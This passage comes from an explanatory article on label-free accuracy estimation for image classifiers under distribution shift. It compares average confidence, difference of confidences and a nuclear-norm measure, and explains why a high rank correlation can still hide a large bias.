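| DomainNet, other visual styles | Xie and colleagues | 0.671 | 0.772 |
| PACS, other visual styles | Xie and colleagues | 0.437 | 0.501 |

(For DomainNet, the paper prints an average ρ of 0.722, but its three networks average 0.772.)

Average confidence ranks corrupted versions of one dataset very well, partly because the corruptions come in five intensities and cover a wide range of accuracies. A high ρ over such a range is weaker evidence that average confidence can correctly rank two hospitals where the classifier's accuracies differ by 3 points.

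Rankings of visual styles are less reliable, and their reliability depends on the classifier. On PACS, ρ was 0.755 for ResNet-18 but only 0.069 for ResNet-50. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, reached 0.895. Rankings of corruptions can also be less reliable with some classifiers. On the bird images, ρ was 0.942 for ResNet-50 but 0.734 for ResNet-101.

Part of the weakness on visual styles may come from how the tests were designed. The same group's *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) reports training a separate network on each style in Office-Home. Its Office-Home results match those in the table, so the correlation probably pools networks with different confidence gaps. This pooling would not affect a user who ranks targets for a single classifier.

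A perfect ρ can also be weak evidence if it comes from only a few test sets. On the cell images from WILDS, AC had a ρ of 1.000 for all three networks in *MANO*. Every individual score reported for that dataset is 0.5 or 1, as would be expected with three test sets. Because the paper takes the absolute value of ρ, a random order of three sets would score 1 a third of the time.

DoC differs from AC by a constant, so the two methods rank targets in the same order, and Deng and colleagues report identical values of ρ for them on all twelve networks. R² differs slightly, probably because they rescaled accuracy and confidence nonlinearly before fitting the line, so the difference between DoC and AC was no longer constant.

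Deng and colleagues improved the ranking by also measuring how widely the predictions spread across the classes, since a failing classifier tends to put many inputs into a few classes. Their measure, the nuclear norm of the table of predicted probabilities, rises with both confidence and spread. It raised the average ρ on the bird images from 0.885 to 0.997. The measure became unreliable when the most common class was at least five times as common as the rarest, because an uneven spread of predictions can then be correct. Methods based on confidence alone were more stable in that test.

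### Why a high correlation allows a large bias

Correlation does not change when every estimate is too high by the same amount, or when the estimates move half as fast as accuracy. Suppose five test sets have these values:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| AC (%) | 85 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 65 |
| Error of AC (points) | +15 | +20 | +25 | +30 | +35 |

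R² and ρ are both exactly 1, yet the MAE is 25 points and the error is largest where the classifier is worst. Real data show a similar combination. On new ENTITY-30 subtypes, AC had an average ρ of 0.926 in Xie and colleagues' tests, but Garg and colleagues, using a different network, found an MAE of 44.0 points.

A user with labels for a few of the sets could fit a line and correct the level, as the fitted DoC estimate does, but the new target has to lie on the same line. Deng and colleagues fitted a line to ConvNeXt's results on corrupted ImageNet images. The sketches and ObjectNet, a set of object photographs collected to control for common biases, fell far from it. This happened with both AC and DoC, although ConvNeXt's ρ on the corruptions was 0.971 with either.

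Even test sets that differ only in the type of corruption can fall off the line relating average confidence (AC) to accuracy. When Xie and colleagues applied ten new corruptions to ImageNet-V2, AC followed a visibly different trend from the one on the original corruptions. But in Deng and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, 200 sets made with random mixtures of new corruptions stayed close to the original line.

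Even if average confidence (AC) ranks test sets correctly for one classifier, it cannot be relied on to rank classifiers by accuracy. Halving a network's softmax temperature raises its AC without changing its accuracy.

### Reading DoC and AC without labels

A large DoC is good evidence that the inputs have changed. Confidence depends only on the input, so two samples from the same distribution would differ in mean confidence only by chance. With 1,000 independent inputs in each sample, the standard error of DoC is at most 2.2 points, so a fall of more than about 4.5 points would be unlikely without a shift.

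DoC is weaker evidence about accuracy. In most of the tests on image networks, accuracy fell by more than confidence, so source accuracy minus DoC overestimated the classifier's accuracy. If even that estimate is too low for a user's purpose, the user has reason to stop using the classifier until someone has labelled a sample. But a low estimate can also be a false alarm, as in the earlier fog example.

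A small DoC is much weaker evidence that accuracy has held up than a large DoC is that accuracy has fallen. At hospital B, mean confidence rose by 3 points while accuracy fell by 8. Xie and colleagues give the example of a letter classifier trained on the Latin alphabet and then run on Cyrillic, where a character that looks like a Latin "B" is a different letter. The classifier would label it "B" with high confidence and be wrong. DoC can also be small because confidence rises on some inputs and falls on others, so the changes cancel out in the average.

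How a user should interpret AC depends on the direction of its bias. Suppose the user needs 80% accuracy. If the classifier is of a type that is usually overconfident under shift, an AC of 65% fairly clearly indicates that it falls short, but an AC of 85% isn't enough to tell whether it meets the requirement. If the classifier may equally well be underconfident, as some newer models are, neither value is enough to tell.

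A small labelled sample from the target distribution can show whether the estimate is too high or too low. With n labelled inputs, the standard error of the confidence gap is at most roughly 50/√n points for a reasonably informative classifier, and the gap's sign is fairly clear once the gap is twice its standard error. About 25 labels are therefore enough to determine the sign of a 20-point bias and about 100 for a 10-point bias, but a 5-point bias needs about 400.
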